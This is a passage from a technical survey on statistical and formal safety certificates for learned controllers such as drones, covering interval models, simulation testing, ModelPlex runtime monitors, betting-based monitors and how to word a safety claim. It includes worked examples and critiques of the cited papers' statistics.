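|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone among obstacles | 4,096 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.3% |
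| Aircraft avoiding another | 303 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with unreliable radio | 411 | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.4% |
| Betting game (coins won) | 480 | 30.65 | 30.78 | 0.5% |

The guarantees are close to the true values, and the observed failure rate is well below the 2.7% bound. Engineers can also leave out the worst few environments, but this weakens the bound. For the drone, leaving out the ten worst raises the bound to 7.5%, and the observed failure rate was 5.7%.

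A tight certificate doesn't mean the policy is good. Few people would accept a drone that completes 71% of its missions. In the vehicle model, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had a guaranteed success probability of 0.0002, with the same 2.7% bound. The theorem covers any policy, but the reinforcement learning policies in these tests stored action probabilities for each state directly rather than using neural networks. The intervals come from the Wilson score formula, an approximation that can miss the true probability more often than intended when a transition is rare. Clopper–Pearson intervals would avoid this problem.

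Certifying one interval model that merges all the environments would be simpler but too pessimistic. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) explains that the merged model combines worst cases that are unlikely to occur together, as the interval model of the two gaps between buildings does. The paper's guarantee keeps the environments separate but assumes that engineers know each sampled environment exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues drop this assumption. They use merged intervals only to train some of their policies, so the pessimism can make those policies too cautious but can't invalidate the certificate.

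*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't need interval models. It runs the frozen policy many times in each sampled environment, computes a lower bound on the policy's average performance there, and combines these bounds into one guarantee. The method works with continuous states, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the size of the system. In a small example, an agent has to survive five steps along a track, and its chance of slipping at each step varies between environments. With 250 environments and 1,000 runs in each, the values certified at 99% confidence were close to the true ones.

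If runs have no time limit, this method requires that the score for the first part of a run never exceed the score for the whole run. "The drone has reached the pad" meets this condition because later events cannot change it. "The drone has not crashed" does not, because a crash could still follow. A claim about avoiding crashes must therefore either cover a fixed period or require the drone to reach the pad without crashing first.

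All these guarantees assume that the sampled environments are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Three hundred consecutive days satisfy neither condition, because weather persists from day to day and the sample may miss a season. If engineers generate the environments in a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the distribution of settings they chose. The interval models also require a list of possible transitions that is the same in every environment. A gust that can throw the drone into the ground at only one site would break this assumption.

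### A policy moved to a new environment

A company that moves a drone to another site needs to know whether the bounds from the old site still hold. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for systems that steer by camera. A neural network estimates the system's position from an image, and a controller acts on the estimate. The paper assumes that the controller and the equations of motion are known, so the only uncertainty is in the estimates.

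The method divides the possible states into cells, collects estimates in each one, and computes Clopper–Pearson intervals for how often each estimate occurs. For every combination of true state and estimate, the controller and the equations of motion determine which cells the system can reach next. This gives an interval MDP, and PRISM computes its lowest probability of success.

Checking this model at a new site requires new estimates from that site. For each cell, the check starts with a prior under which all distributions of estimates are equally likely, and updates it with the new counts. The prior has the same effect as one extra observation of each possible estimate. In one example with 11 possible estimates and 28 observations, it therefore supplies 11 of the 39 counts. Many distributions are then drawn from the updated belief, and the share that lie inside the old intervals is the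 posterior probability that the old model covers the new site in that cell. Unlike a confidence level, this is a probability about the site itself, and it depends on the prior.

In the main study, an agent starts in the corner of a square area and has to come within two units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting the barriers behind it. The agent knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random noise. The model has 576 cells. The verified probability of success from the starting corner was 0.69. The researchers then added a constant error to the estimates to create new environments:

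| Environment | Observed success | Posterior probability that the model is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four datasets) | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Error of 2.45 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Error of 2.70 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Error of 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 |

The table shows three of the ten shifted environments, and the result was 0 in all ten. Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't determine whether those environments belonged inside or outside the model. But success falls from 100% to about half somewhere in that range, and engineers would most need a warning there. A few dozen test runs would show that an agent fails half the time.

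The data from the new environments could also have been used to estimate the agent's success rate directly. In the unchanged environment, the runs alone show with 99% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99.4% of the time, a much stronger bound than the verified 69%. The model is more useful when the new data do not come from complete missions, for instance when someone carries the camera around a new site before the first flight.

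The verified bound depends heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 0.036 to 0.9998 when the cells shrank from one unit to half a unit wide. The main study also used half-unit cells, so the comparison must have differed from it in some other way, such as the starting position.

### Why the reported validity is too high

The bound of 0.69 carries over to a new environment if the old intervals contain the true distribution of estimates in every cell the system can reach. Peper and colleagues compute the probability that the intervals do so in each cell separately, and report the median. With a median of 0.7, almost half of the cells could still have a probability of zero, for example because low sun dazzles the camera on one side of the area.

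Since the method updates its belief about each cell independently, the probability that the model covers all of them is the product of the individual probabilities. For 576 cells with 0.99 each, this product is 0.003. The paper mentions the lowest probability among the cells as a conservative alternative, but the product can't be higher than that and is usually much lower. The study shows that the median can still serve as an alarm for large changes, but it isn't the probability that the paper's theorem requires.

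The intervals have a similar problem, because the published algorithm appears to divide the allowed error of 5% among the possible estimates in one cell, but not among the cells. All the intervals for a single cell then hold together with 95% confidence, but on average up to 29 of the 576 cells could have at least one wrong interval. The verified probability of 0.69 therefore lacks the 95% confidence that the paper assigns to it. Dividing the error among the cells as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and lower the verified probability.

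The model may also lack some transitions. The algorithm finds the possible next cells by trying only the corners of each cell, but a neural controller might steer left at every corner and right somewhere in between. The model covered every recorded run, though, which makes a large omission unlikely. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data. With 200 samples per cell, an estimate that never occurred could still have a probability of about 1.5%.

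Another assumption is that errors at different steps are independent. If a network misjudges 10% of images independently, the chance that it misjudges five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If glare lasting several seconds causes the errors, the network could misjudge five in a row almost 10% of the time.

Peper and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The car uses real image processing and a neural controller, and the model has 1,008 cells. They verified a success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car was already close to the top and moving towards it at or near full speed, so these results are little evidence about the harder part of the task. They name the size of the models as the main limitation.

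### A policy trained in simulation

A four-rotor drone has 12 state variables, including its position, its tilt and their rates of change. With ten cells per variable, a model would have a trillion cells. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, avoid this by checking complete simulated runs. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The method alternates between training and testing:

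1. Train a network on a set of scenarios.
2. Freeze it and run it on new random scenarios.
3. If it breaks a safety limit or scores below the promised level in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If enough new scenarios in a row succeed, accept the policy.

The training method is an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to the network's weights, compares the results in simulation, and moves the weights in the direction that worked better. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which reuses the procedure for other robot controllers, notes that this training still works when a controller acts very frequently. Reinforcement learning can perform poorly in that case because consecutive states are almost identical.

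The method certifies, with 99% confidence, that an accepted policy breaks a safety limit or scores too low in at most 1% of scenarios. For one frozen policy tested once, 459 successes in a row would be enough to support that claim. But the method tests a new policy after every failure, and each test allows up to a 1% chance of accepting a bad policy. If it tested 20 bad policies, the chance of accepting one of them could be as high as 18%.

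The tests seem strict enough to keep the total error small over repeated rounds. *SMC-ES*, by Curcio and colleagues, introduced the testing loop and requires a policy to succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. A policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing such a test, so the total chance of accepting one would stay below 1% even over 200 rounds. The paper's proof does not include this calculation. Anyone who uses a shorter test should divide the allowed error among the planned rounds.

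### How large a region the tests cover

The August paper also tries to make the set of safe starting states as large as possible. It starts with a region where control theory proves that a simple linear controller is safe if a linear model of the machine is accurate. It then stretches the region in one direction at a time, retrains the network and tests it again. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for the drone.

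If these factors refer to volume, as the paper's stated objective suggests, they differ mostly because the cart has four state variables and the drone has 12. In both cases, the region became about 57% longer in an average direction. The larger regions also have a weaker guarantee, because the statistical certificate allows failures from 1% of starting states, while the linear controller's proof covers every starting state in its region.

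Where this 1% lies could matter a great deal. The tests choose starting states uniformly from the region, and in 12 dimensions almost all of the volume is near the edge. Only 1% of it lies within 68% of the distance from the center to the edge in every direction. The certificate would therefore still hold for a policy that fails from every starting state near the middle, close to a stable hover, where a drone spends much of its time. Such a policy is unlikely, because runs from the edge have to end near the middle and so test the policy there too. Engineers can remove the doubt by running a separate test with starting states near the middle.

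For comparison, the researchers trained four policies with reinforcement learning and tested them from the initial regions. These policies broke a safety limit in 3% to 14% of cart scenarios and 5% to 48% of drone scenarios. The July paper applied the same kind of safety test to 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, and only six passed. It also reports a policy for a simulated humanoid that never fell in its tests. The certificate supports only the claim that this policy falls in at most 1% of scenarios, but the paper describes it as guaranteed never to fall.

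### Hardware results

Curcio and colleagues tested their final policies on a real cart and a real drone, using one version trained with noise in its observations and actions and one trained without. Both versions balanced the cart's pole from three starting positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. Without the fan, the version trained with noise settled within 58 to 85 time steps, while the linear controller took at least 953. On the drone, both versions flew a course of waypoints in a cage four metres wide, with and without the fan. The linear controller completed the course without the fan but failed with it.

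These results are encouraging for policies trained only in simulation, but they do not usefully bound the failure rate. If the cart had one run for each starting position and fan setting, six successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 39%. A motion-capture system also gave the drone its exact position, so the tests left out the errors a camera-based system would make.

Other results in the paper show that a certificate obtained in simulation doesn't guarantee transfer. The researchers tried policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same statistical test on the smaller initial region. One failed to stabilise the pole. For the drone, both first-stage policies failed in a more detailed simulator supplied by the manufacturer. The researchers conclude that a policy needs a larger verified region to transfer. This may be true, but the final policies had also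 trained for longer, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The paper doesn't use a simulation-gap function or any other bound on the difference between the simulator and the real drone, so its 1% limit on failures applies only to the simulator. To show with 95% confidence that the real drone fails in at most 1% of scenarios, engineers would need about 300 flights without a failure, with starting states and disturbances chosen the same way as in the simulator.

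### What each design assumes

| Design | Main assumptions | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled environments with interval MDPs | Engineers know which transitions are possible, and new environments come from the same mix as the sampled ones | 80,980 states, in a communication protocol |
| Validation in a new environment | Engineers know the controller and the equations of motion, and perception errors at different steps are independent | 1,008 cells, from two state variables |
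| Statistical testing in simulation | The simulator matches the machine, and starting states and disturbances occur as often as assumed | 12 state variables on hardware, and a humanoid in simulation |

Testing whole runs handles the largest systems because it ignores what happens inside a run, but this also means it needs many runs to rule out rare failures. To show that a crash happens on at most one mission in a million, engineers would need about three million simulated missions without a crash. An interval model can establish such a low probability from the probabilities of more frequent events. If a crash requires a hazard followed by a failed recovery, and each has a probability of at most one in 1,000, the combined probability is at most one in a million. Several thousand samples of each event may be enough to show this. The calculation is valid only if the model's structure is right,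 and in particular if a crash can't happen any other way.

Engineers could also combine the methods, using statistical testing to find a good policy in simulation and then flight data to build an interval model of the few situations in which the policy came close to a limit. They would need new data for the second step, because data used to choose the policy would make it look safer than it is.

### What happens when the policy changes

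None of these certificates automatically applies to a retrained policy. How much work engineers have to repeat depends on what their data describe.

The interval MDPs built from sampled environments have separate intervals for each action, so engineers can compute the new policy's worst case without new flights, though the intervals are wide for states the old policy seldom reached. With the newer method that uses only runs of the policy, engineers have to repeat all the runs with the new policy. In both cases, they can reuse the verification environments only if those environments did not influence the retraining. If the engineers retrained the policy because it had failed in two of the 300 environments, all 300 have become training data, and the engineers have to sample new ones for the new certificate.

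If engineers retrain only the controller of a camera-based system, the intervals for the position estimates remain valid, but the engineers have to recompute which cells the system can reach and run PRISM again. In the studies by Peper and colleagues, building the model took two to five minutes on a laptop. If engineers retrain the vision network, its errors change, so they have to recompute every interval at both the old site and the new one. They can do this by running the new network on stored images that it wasn't trained on.

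A policy certified by simulated runs needs a completely new test after retraining. Curcio and colleagues restart their test from the beginning after each round of retraining and apply the certificate only to the final policy. The test takes little computation compared with the training, which took 14 to 32 hours on 1,000 processor cores for the drone. Hardware tests are more expensive to repeat, and earlier successful flights are no evidence about the new network unless engineers can show that it behaves almost identically to the old one.

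For a very small change, the coupling bound from the section on sensitivity can provide this evidence, as long as engineers can limit how often the old and new networks disagree in every state the drone can reach, not just on average.

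## Checking the model's assumptions during operation

Conformance tests before deployment show that the model covered the runs engineers recorded, but later runs may differ. A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the system operates, whether its behaviour still fits the verified model. The proof shows that every run of the model is safe, so it applies to the current run for as long as the monitor confirms that this could be a run of the model.

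ModelPlex is a method for deriving such monitors from a safety proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain it with a water tank that holds m litres and currently contains x. A controller chooses the net flow f into the tank, where a negative f drains it, and chooses again within ε seconds. The proof shows that the tank never overflows if every choice satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

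The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank by the time of the next choice. If the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and ε is half a second, the controller may choose an inflow of up to 2 litres per second.

### Why checking the level is too late

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the level exceeds 10 litres, but by then the tank has overflowed. Checking the proof's invariant would also be too late, because the invariant is also that the level lies between 0 and m.

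Suppose the tank contains 9.9 litres and the controller chooses an inflow of 2. The level is still within its limits, so a monitor that looks only at the level passes, and the tank overflows within half a second. A monitor that looks at the chosen flow rejects it immediately, since the limit at 9.9 litres is 0.2. ModelPlex therefore checks steps as well as states, using three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks in the tank | If the check fails |
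|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the valves move | The proof covers the chosen flow | A safe flow replaces it |
| Prediction monitor | Before the valves move | The tank can't overflow before the next check, even if the real flow is somewhat off | A safe flow replaces it |
| Model monitor | After the next measurement | The model could have produced the change in level | The system switches to a fallback |

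If the tank contains 9 litres and the controller chooses an inflow of 2, the controller monitor passes. But if the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.5, as much as 9 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 10.25 litres could have entered the tank by the next check. The model monitor would detect the difference only after the overflow. The prediction monitor prevents it by requiring

9 + (f + 0.5) × 0.5 ≤ 10,

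which allows an inflow of at most 1.5.

If the model monitor fails, the tank still hasn't overflowed, provided the prediction monitor passed on the previous step and the flow error stayed within 0.5. Frequent failures suggest that engineers should revise the model. Platzer notes in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that the proof's starting condition also needs a check, and that the system should be off if that check fails.

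### Deriving a monitor from the proof

The safety theorem uses [α]Q, which is about every run of the model α. A monitor needs the related formula ⟨α⟩Q, which means that at least one run of α ends with Q true. Let x be the level at the previous measurement, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the new level, the chosen flow and the time since the last choice. The monitor has to check whether

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺),

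or in words, whether some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. This is hard to evaluate while the tank is running, because α contains free choices and a differential equation. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies the formula in advance:

1. It replaces the model's repeated loop with a single pass, since the monitor can check each pass separately.
2. It replaces each free choice with the observed value, so the controller's choice of f becomes f⁺.
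3. It solves the differential equation, which gives a new level of x + f⁺t⁺.
4. It drops every condition that it can prove in advance and keeps the rest as the monitor.

For the tank, these conditions remain:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0.

Each simplification produces a formula that is either equivalent to the previous one or stricter, so the model can make any step that passes. The correctness theorem establishes that the current state satisfies the safety property if the system started in a state that satisfies the starting condition and every step so far has passed the model monitor. As in simulation conformance, the steps form a run of the model, which the safety proof covers. Quantities that appear in neither the model nor the property, such as the water temperature, can change freely.

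Mitsch and Platzer prove similar theorems for the other two monitors. They also show that the derivation can be fully automatic if the model has no nested loops, its differential equations are solvable, and the disturbance has a constant bound.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is safe. For example, a real bouncing ball violates the monitors Platzer gives for the model of a lossless ball, although it stays within the height limit proved for the model.

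The tank's monitor has a similar problem, because a real sensor will almost never measure x⁺ as exactly x + f⁺t⁺. Engineers can add the expected errors to the model, prove safety again and derive a new monitor, as Mitsch and Platzer do for errors in the sensor, the flow and the clock. If they only loosened the check, the theorem would no longer apply. Suppose the sensor can be off by 0.1 litres, the real inflow can be 25% above the chosen one, and the clock can run 10% slow. At a reading of 9 litres, the new proof allows an inflow of at most about 1.3 instead of 2.

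### How large the monitors are

In the 2014 conference version of the paper, Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the tank and for four earlier case studies. The table gives each monitor's size as the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula. A dash means they reported no monitor of that kind.

| System | Model monitor | Controller monitor | Prediction monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
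| Water tank | 32 | 20 | 43 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1,111 | 84 | – |
| Car obeying speed limits | 19,850 | – | – |
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | – | 121 | – |
| European train control | – | 153 | – |

The time to evaluate a monitor grows only in proportion to its size, so even the largest should be practical on an ordinary processor. The two large model monitors contain many redundant conditions because they were too big for the software meant to simplify them. The 2016 version avoids much of this redundancy and proves each monitor correct while deriving it. The sizes don't show how often a real car or robot would trigger its monitor.

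To account for rounding, Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the formulas with interval arithmetic, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. Platzer also describes VeriPhy, a series of tools that translates the monitors into machine code and proves each stage correct.

### Wrapping a learned policy

The controller monitor doesn't depend on how the controller selects actions, so it can be used with an unverified neural network. If the network outputs an action that fails the monitor's check, a safe action replaces it. The proof then covers the network and monitor together without any analysis of the network's weights. Writing out every decision of a complex policy in the model is often impossible. Platzer estimates that doing so for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, would have taken about half a trillion cases.

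Engineers can add the monitor after training or also use it during training. Platzer points out that a policy trained without the monitor may perform worse with it, because the monitor's interventions change the environment the policy learned in. A policy trained with the monitor can learn which actions are unsafe before any accident happens, and training often takes less time. But the policy may come to rely on the monitor's corrections, so engineers shouldn't assume it would be safe without them.

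The same check can also serve as a specification before deployment. Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive a controller monitor for their neural car controller. If a verifier proves that the network's output passes this monitor in every state the invariant allows, the network's actions need no check during operation, though the physical part of the model still needs a monitor. This works because, under the definition of a correct controller monitor used in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), the verified controller could have made any choice that passes the check.

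*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends restricting or changing an action when the only problem is that it would break a safety constraint. If the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold, it recommends handing control to a verified controller instead.

### Keeping several candidate models

A single model leaves the system without a proof as soon as a check fails. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several models instead, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

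1. Discard each model whose model monitor failed on the last step.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models allow.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose among these actions.

Suppose engineers don't know whether the water tank's real flow is 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times the chosen flow. At 9 litres, the three models allow inflows of up to 2, 1.6 and 1.33, so the controller must stay at or below 1.33 to satisfy all of them. It chooses 1, and half a second later an accurate sensor reads 9.5 litres. The other two models predicted 9.625 and 9.75, so the algorithm discards them. The controller may now choose an inflow of up to 1, while the strictest model would have allowed only 0.67.

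The safety theorem requires that one of the starting models is accurate, though nobody needs to know which, and that the models not yet discarded always have at least one allowed action in common. The accurate model never fails its own monitor, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the controller takes is safe under that model.

Another version of the algorithm favours actions that help tell the models apart. If every state offers a safe action that would rule out each wrong model, then with probability 1 only the accurate model eventually remains. Fulton and Platzer also describe ways to produce new candidate models by changing a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

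Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, different in each episode, scaled the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, they report no collisions, compared with 204 for an earlier method that used a single model, and a higher total reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step onto a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models before each new part of the task.

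Both experiments included a suitable model among the candidates, so they don't show what happens when every candidate is wrong. The published algorithm is dangerous in this case because, once it has discarded every model, no monitor is left to forbid any action and it treats all actions as allowed. Anyone who implements the algorithm should add a rule that triggers a fallback when no models remain.

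### When the guarantee is a probability

The monitors described so far check whether each step is possible under the model, but a single step rarely refutes a claim about probabilities. The mission model allows the drone to enter Hazard, so these monitors raise no alarm even if the drone does so three times as often as the model predicts. To check probabilities, a monitor has to collect evidence over many steps without raising too many false alarms, however long it runs.

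*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on betting. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state whose average value after the next step is no higher than its current value, or is lower by at least a required amount. The drone's crash probability is such a certificate. It is about 0.005 in Working, 0.055 in Hazard, 1 in Crash and 0 in Done.

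The monitor scores each step by dividing the change in this value by the largest possible fall. A step from Working scores −1 if the drone finishes, 0 if it stays in Working and 10 if it enters Hazard. In the verified model, the average score is 0.01 × 10 − 0.10 = 0.

The monitor can track the balance of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and stakes a tenth of the balance on every step from Working. Each visit to Hazard doubles the balance, and each finished mission reduces it by 10%. As long as the average score is zero or less, the balance can't grow on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the balance reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

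If p rises from 0.01 to 0.03, each mission has about a 1.5% chance of a crash, and the balance typically reaches 20 after roughly 300 steps, or 30 missions. By then, there is about a one in three chance that at least one drone has crashed. A statistical monitor can therefore stop a fleet from flying for months under a false model, but it can't ensure that each flight is safe.

This monitor tests the guarantee rather than every number in the model. The average score from Working is 10p − d, which would be −0.01 if p were 0.012 and d were 0.13. The model would then be wrong, but the crash probability would be slightly lower than claimed, and an alarm would be unlikely.

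Giacobbe and colleagues adjust the stake using earlier scores. One version weights them all equally, while another gives more weight to scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 simulated runs raised an alarm after a change that broke the certificate. Where at least half the runs did, it also gives the median delay, measured in observations.

| Change to the system | Equal weight | More weight to nearby states |
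|---|---|---|
| Building with 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building with 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Control input 5% too weak | 19 | 16 |
| Control input 20% too weak | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

Giving nearby states more weight helps when the certificate fails only in part of the state space, because good scores elsewhere would otherwise hide the failure. Across the 18 settings of this kind, this weighting raised the detection rate from 29.7% to 83.8%. Small violations can still go unnoticed for a very long time.

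The researchers also tested 16 learned controllers under changed dynamics. The version that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, and the version that weights states equally did so in about 11%. The certificate may still have held in some of the runs without an alarm, so these figures are not exactly detection rates.

### Other monitors for neural systems

A barrier certificate is a function, sometimes a neural network, that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) measured how often two monitors raised false alarms when such a certificate was valid. The highest rates from any tested starting state were 11.4% and 3.5%. Both were below the guaranteed limit, but a false alarm on one run in nine would be hard to accept if each alarm ends a mission.

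A monitor can check for violations before the system encounters them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach and verifies the certificate only in that region. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation.

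Robots controlled by large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, often have no safety proof whose assumptions could be monitored. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) instead scores how much a run differs from successful ones. It evaluates monitors by their false-alarm rate and their average time to detect a failure. That average includes only detected failures, so a monitor that misses most failures could still have a short detection time. A comparison of such monitors should therefore also include the share of failures each one detects.

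### What monitoring still assumes

All of this depends on a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model between checks. If a burst pipe adds 3 litres per second to a tank holding 9 litres, an inflow of 1.5 litres per second causes an overflow before the next check, even though the prediction monitor passed. Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety if this deviation has no limit. Without one, their monitors still detect deviations when measurements are taken, but the fallback may come too late. The limit has to come from physical knowledge or earlier tests.

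The sensors also have to be accurate. Suppose the level sensor always reads one litre too low. The changes in level look correct, so the model monitor's check passes at every step, and the controller keeps filling until the sensor reads 10 and the tank has overflowed. A second, independent sensor could reveal the error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a monitor can detect a violated assumption only if it receives the relevant information. This seriously limits monitoring of a policy that steers a drone by camera, since the drone may have no other measurement of its true position.

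Checks must happen on time. If another program delays the controller so that a full second passes instead of half a second, a tank holding 9 litres overflows at an inflow of 2 litres per second. The model monitor checks the elapsed time, but it can do so only after the delay.

Finally, a safe fallback has to exist in every state where the monitor might need it. The tank can drain at up to 1 litre per second, so with a flow error of at most 0.5, the controller can always lower the level of a full tank. With an error of up to 1.5, a full tank could overflow even at the maximum drain rate. The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, if a monitor detects on a wet road that a car's brakes are weaker than assumed, the fallback of braking may not stop the car in time.

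*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down five things for each assumption that a monitor checks. For the tank's flow error, they might be:

- the assumption, that the real flow stays within 0.5 litres per second of the chosen one;
- the signal and how often it arrives, here a level reading every half second;
- the rule for an alarm, such as a level more than 0.25 litres from the prediction, plus the known sensor error;
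- the response and its deadline, which is to start draining before the next reading;
- the person who decides when the tank may fill again.

The same paper advises engineers to specify what happens when the monitor fails, for example because its data are out of date. It also recommends watching for gradual changes. If the prediction monitor overrides the controller more often each week, the safety margin may be shrinking even though the tank has never overflowed.

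## Wording the claim that the evidence supports

Suppose the drone's manufacturer sums up its proofs, flights and monitoring in one sentence: "Our neural policy is proven 99% safe with 95% confidence." An operator can't tell what counts as safe, whether the 99% refers to missions, days or drones, which weather the claim covers, or whether it still holds after a software update. No flight record could refute the claim, because the manufacturer could always say it meant something else.

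A usable certificate states the safety property, the bound on failure, the set of systems covered, the evidence that the deployed system belongs to that set, the confidence in that evidence, and the events that void the certificate.

To write one for the mission, the engineers need data on d, p and c, and on q, the chance per step that a gust throws the drone from Working straight into the ground. They freeze the policy and fly 1,200 missions with a safety pilot, who takes over whenever the drone enters Hazard. This saves drones, but it leaves the engineers with no flight data on c. They assume that a hazard ends in a crash only if a motor fails to restart, and test 2,000 restarts on the ground. Then they divide an error allowance of 5% equally among four one-sided bounds:

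| Probability | Observed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| d, Working to Done | 1,200 of 12,000 steps | at least 0.093 |
| p, Working to Hazard | 120 of 12,000 steps | at most 0.0123 |
| q, Working to Crash | 0 of 12,000 steps | at most 0.0004 |
| c, Hazard to Crash | 100 of 2,000 restarts | at most 0.063 |

The worst case within these bounds is

(q + pc) / (d + q + pc) ≈ 0.0125.

The observed frequencies match the verified model exactly, and that model crashes on only one mission in 201. Even so, the data don't support the claim of at most one crash in 100 missions, so the certificate has to use a larger number:

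| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Property | The drone does not hit the ground or an obstacle hard enough to damage it between take-off and landing |
| Failure bound | At most 13 missions in 1,000 violate this property |
| Systems covered | Every drone that fits the four-state model, with the gust added, and stays within the four bounds at every step |
| Evidence | 1,200 missions with policy version 4.2 at one site in winds below 8 m/s, and 2,000 restarts on the ground. Assumed without data: motors restart as reliably in the air as on the ground, and the bounds hold on each day of flying, not just on average |
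| Confidence | 95% that all four bounds hold. This is a confidence level, not the probability that this drone is safe |
| Void if | Anyone changes the policy, motors or battery type; the drone flies at another site or in winds of 8 m/s or more; a runtime monitor raises an alarm |

An auditor can recompute the failure bound in a minute, so most of the audit should focus on the evidence, including how much each untested assumption affects the bound. For example, if motors failed to restart in the air at twice the maximum rate consistent with the ground tests, the bound would rise from 0.0125 to 0.021, which is a good reason to test some restarts in flight.

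The auditor should also check that the engineers froze the policy and fixed the number of missions before the 1,200 missions began. Someone needs to be able to notice each event that would void the claim. For example, if the claim holds only below a certain wind speed, someone needs to measure the wind at the site.

### Adding doubt about the model to a proved bound

The certificate states the failure bound of 0.013 separately from the 95% confidence level. Adding the remaining 5% to the 1.3% chance of a crash, for a total of 6.3%, would be invalid because the 5% comes from a confidence level, and the chance that this particular bound is wrong can be much higher or lower.

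Suppose a regulator accepts any drone design that completes 299 missions without a crash, which is the test for a crash probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Bad designs crash on slightly more than 1% of missions and pass about 5% of the time. Good designs crash on 0.5% and pass 22% of the time. The regulator tests 100 designs:

| Designs tested | Bad designs accepted | Good designs accepted | Share of accepted designs that are bad |
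|---|---|---|---|
| 90 bad, 10 good | 4.5 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 10 bad, 90 good | 0.5 | 20.1 | 2.4% |

The two rows have the same confidence level but different shares of bad designs among those tested. A confidence level contains no information about that share.

A posterior probability does use such information, through its prior. Let r be the posterior probability that the deployed system lies outside the set the proof covers, and let b be the proved bound on failure within that set. If we assume the worst, that a system outside the set always fails, then

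probability of failure ≤ b(1 − r) + r = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − r).

With b = 0.01 and r = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595. Most of it comes from doubt about the model, so a better proof hardly helps:

| Proved bound b | Probability r that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0510 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0500 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0110 |

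A safeguard that works even when the model is wrong can help more than a better proof. Suppose a parachute limits crashes to one mission in ten for any drone outside the covered set. With the same proof and the same 5% chance that the drone is outside that set, the overall bound falls from 0.0595 to 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0145.

The combined number is right for a single mission but misleading for a fleet. Over 1,000 missions, a bound of 0.0595 works out to up to about 60 expected crashes. But the fleet should expect at most ten if the model is right, and could lose every drone if it is wrong. All the missions share the same doubt about the model, so it doesn't average out, and fleet operators need to see b and r separately.

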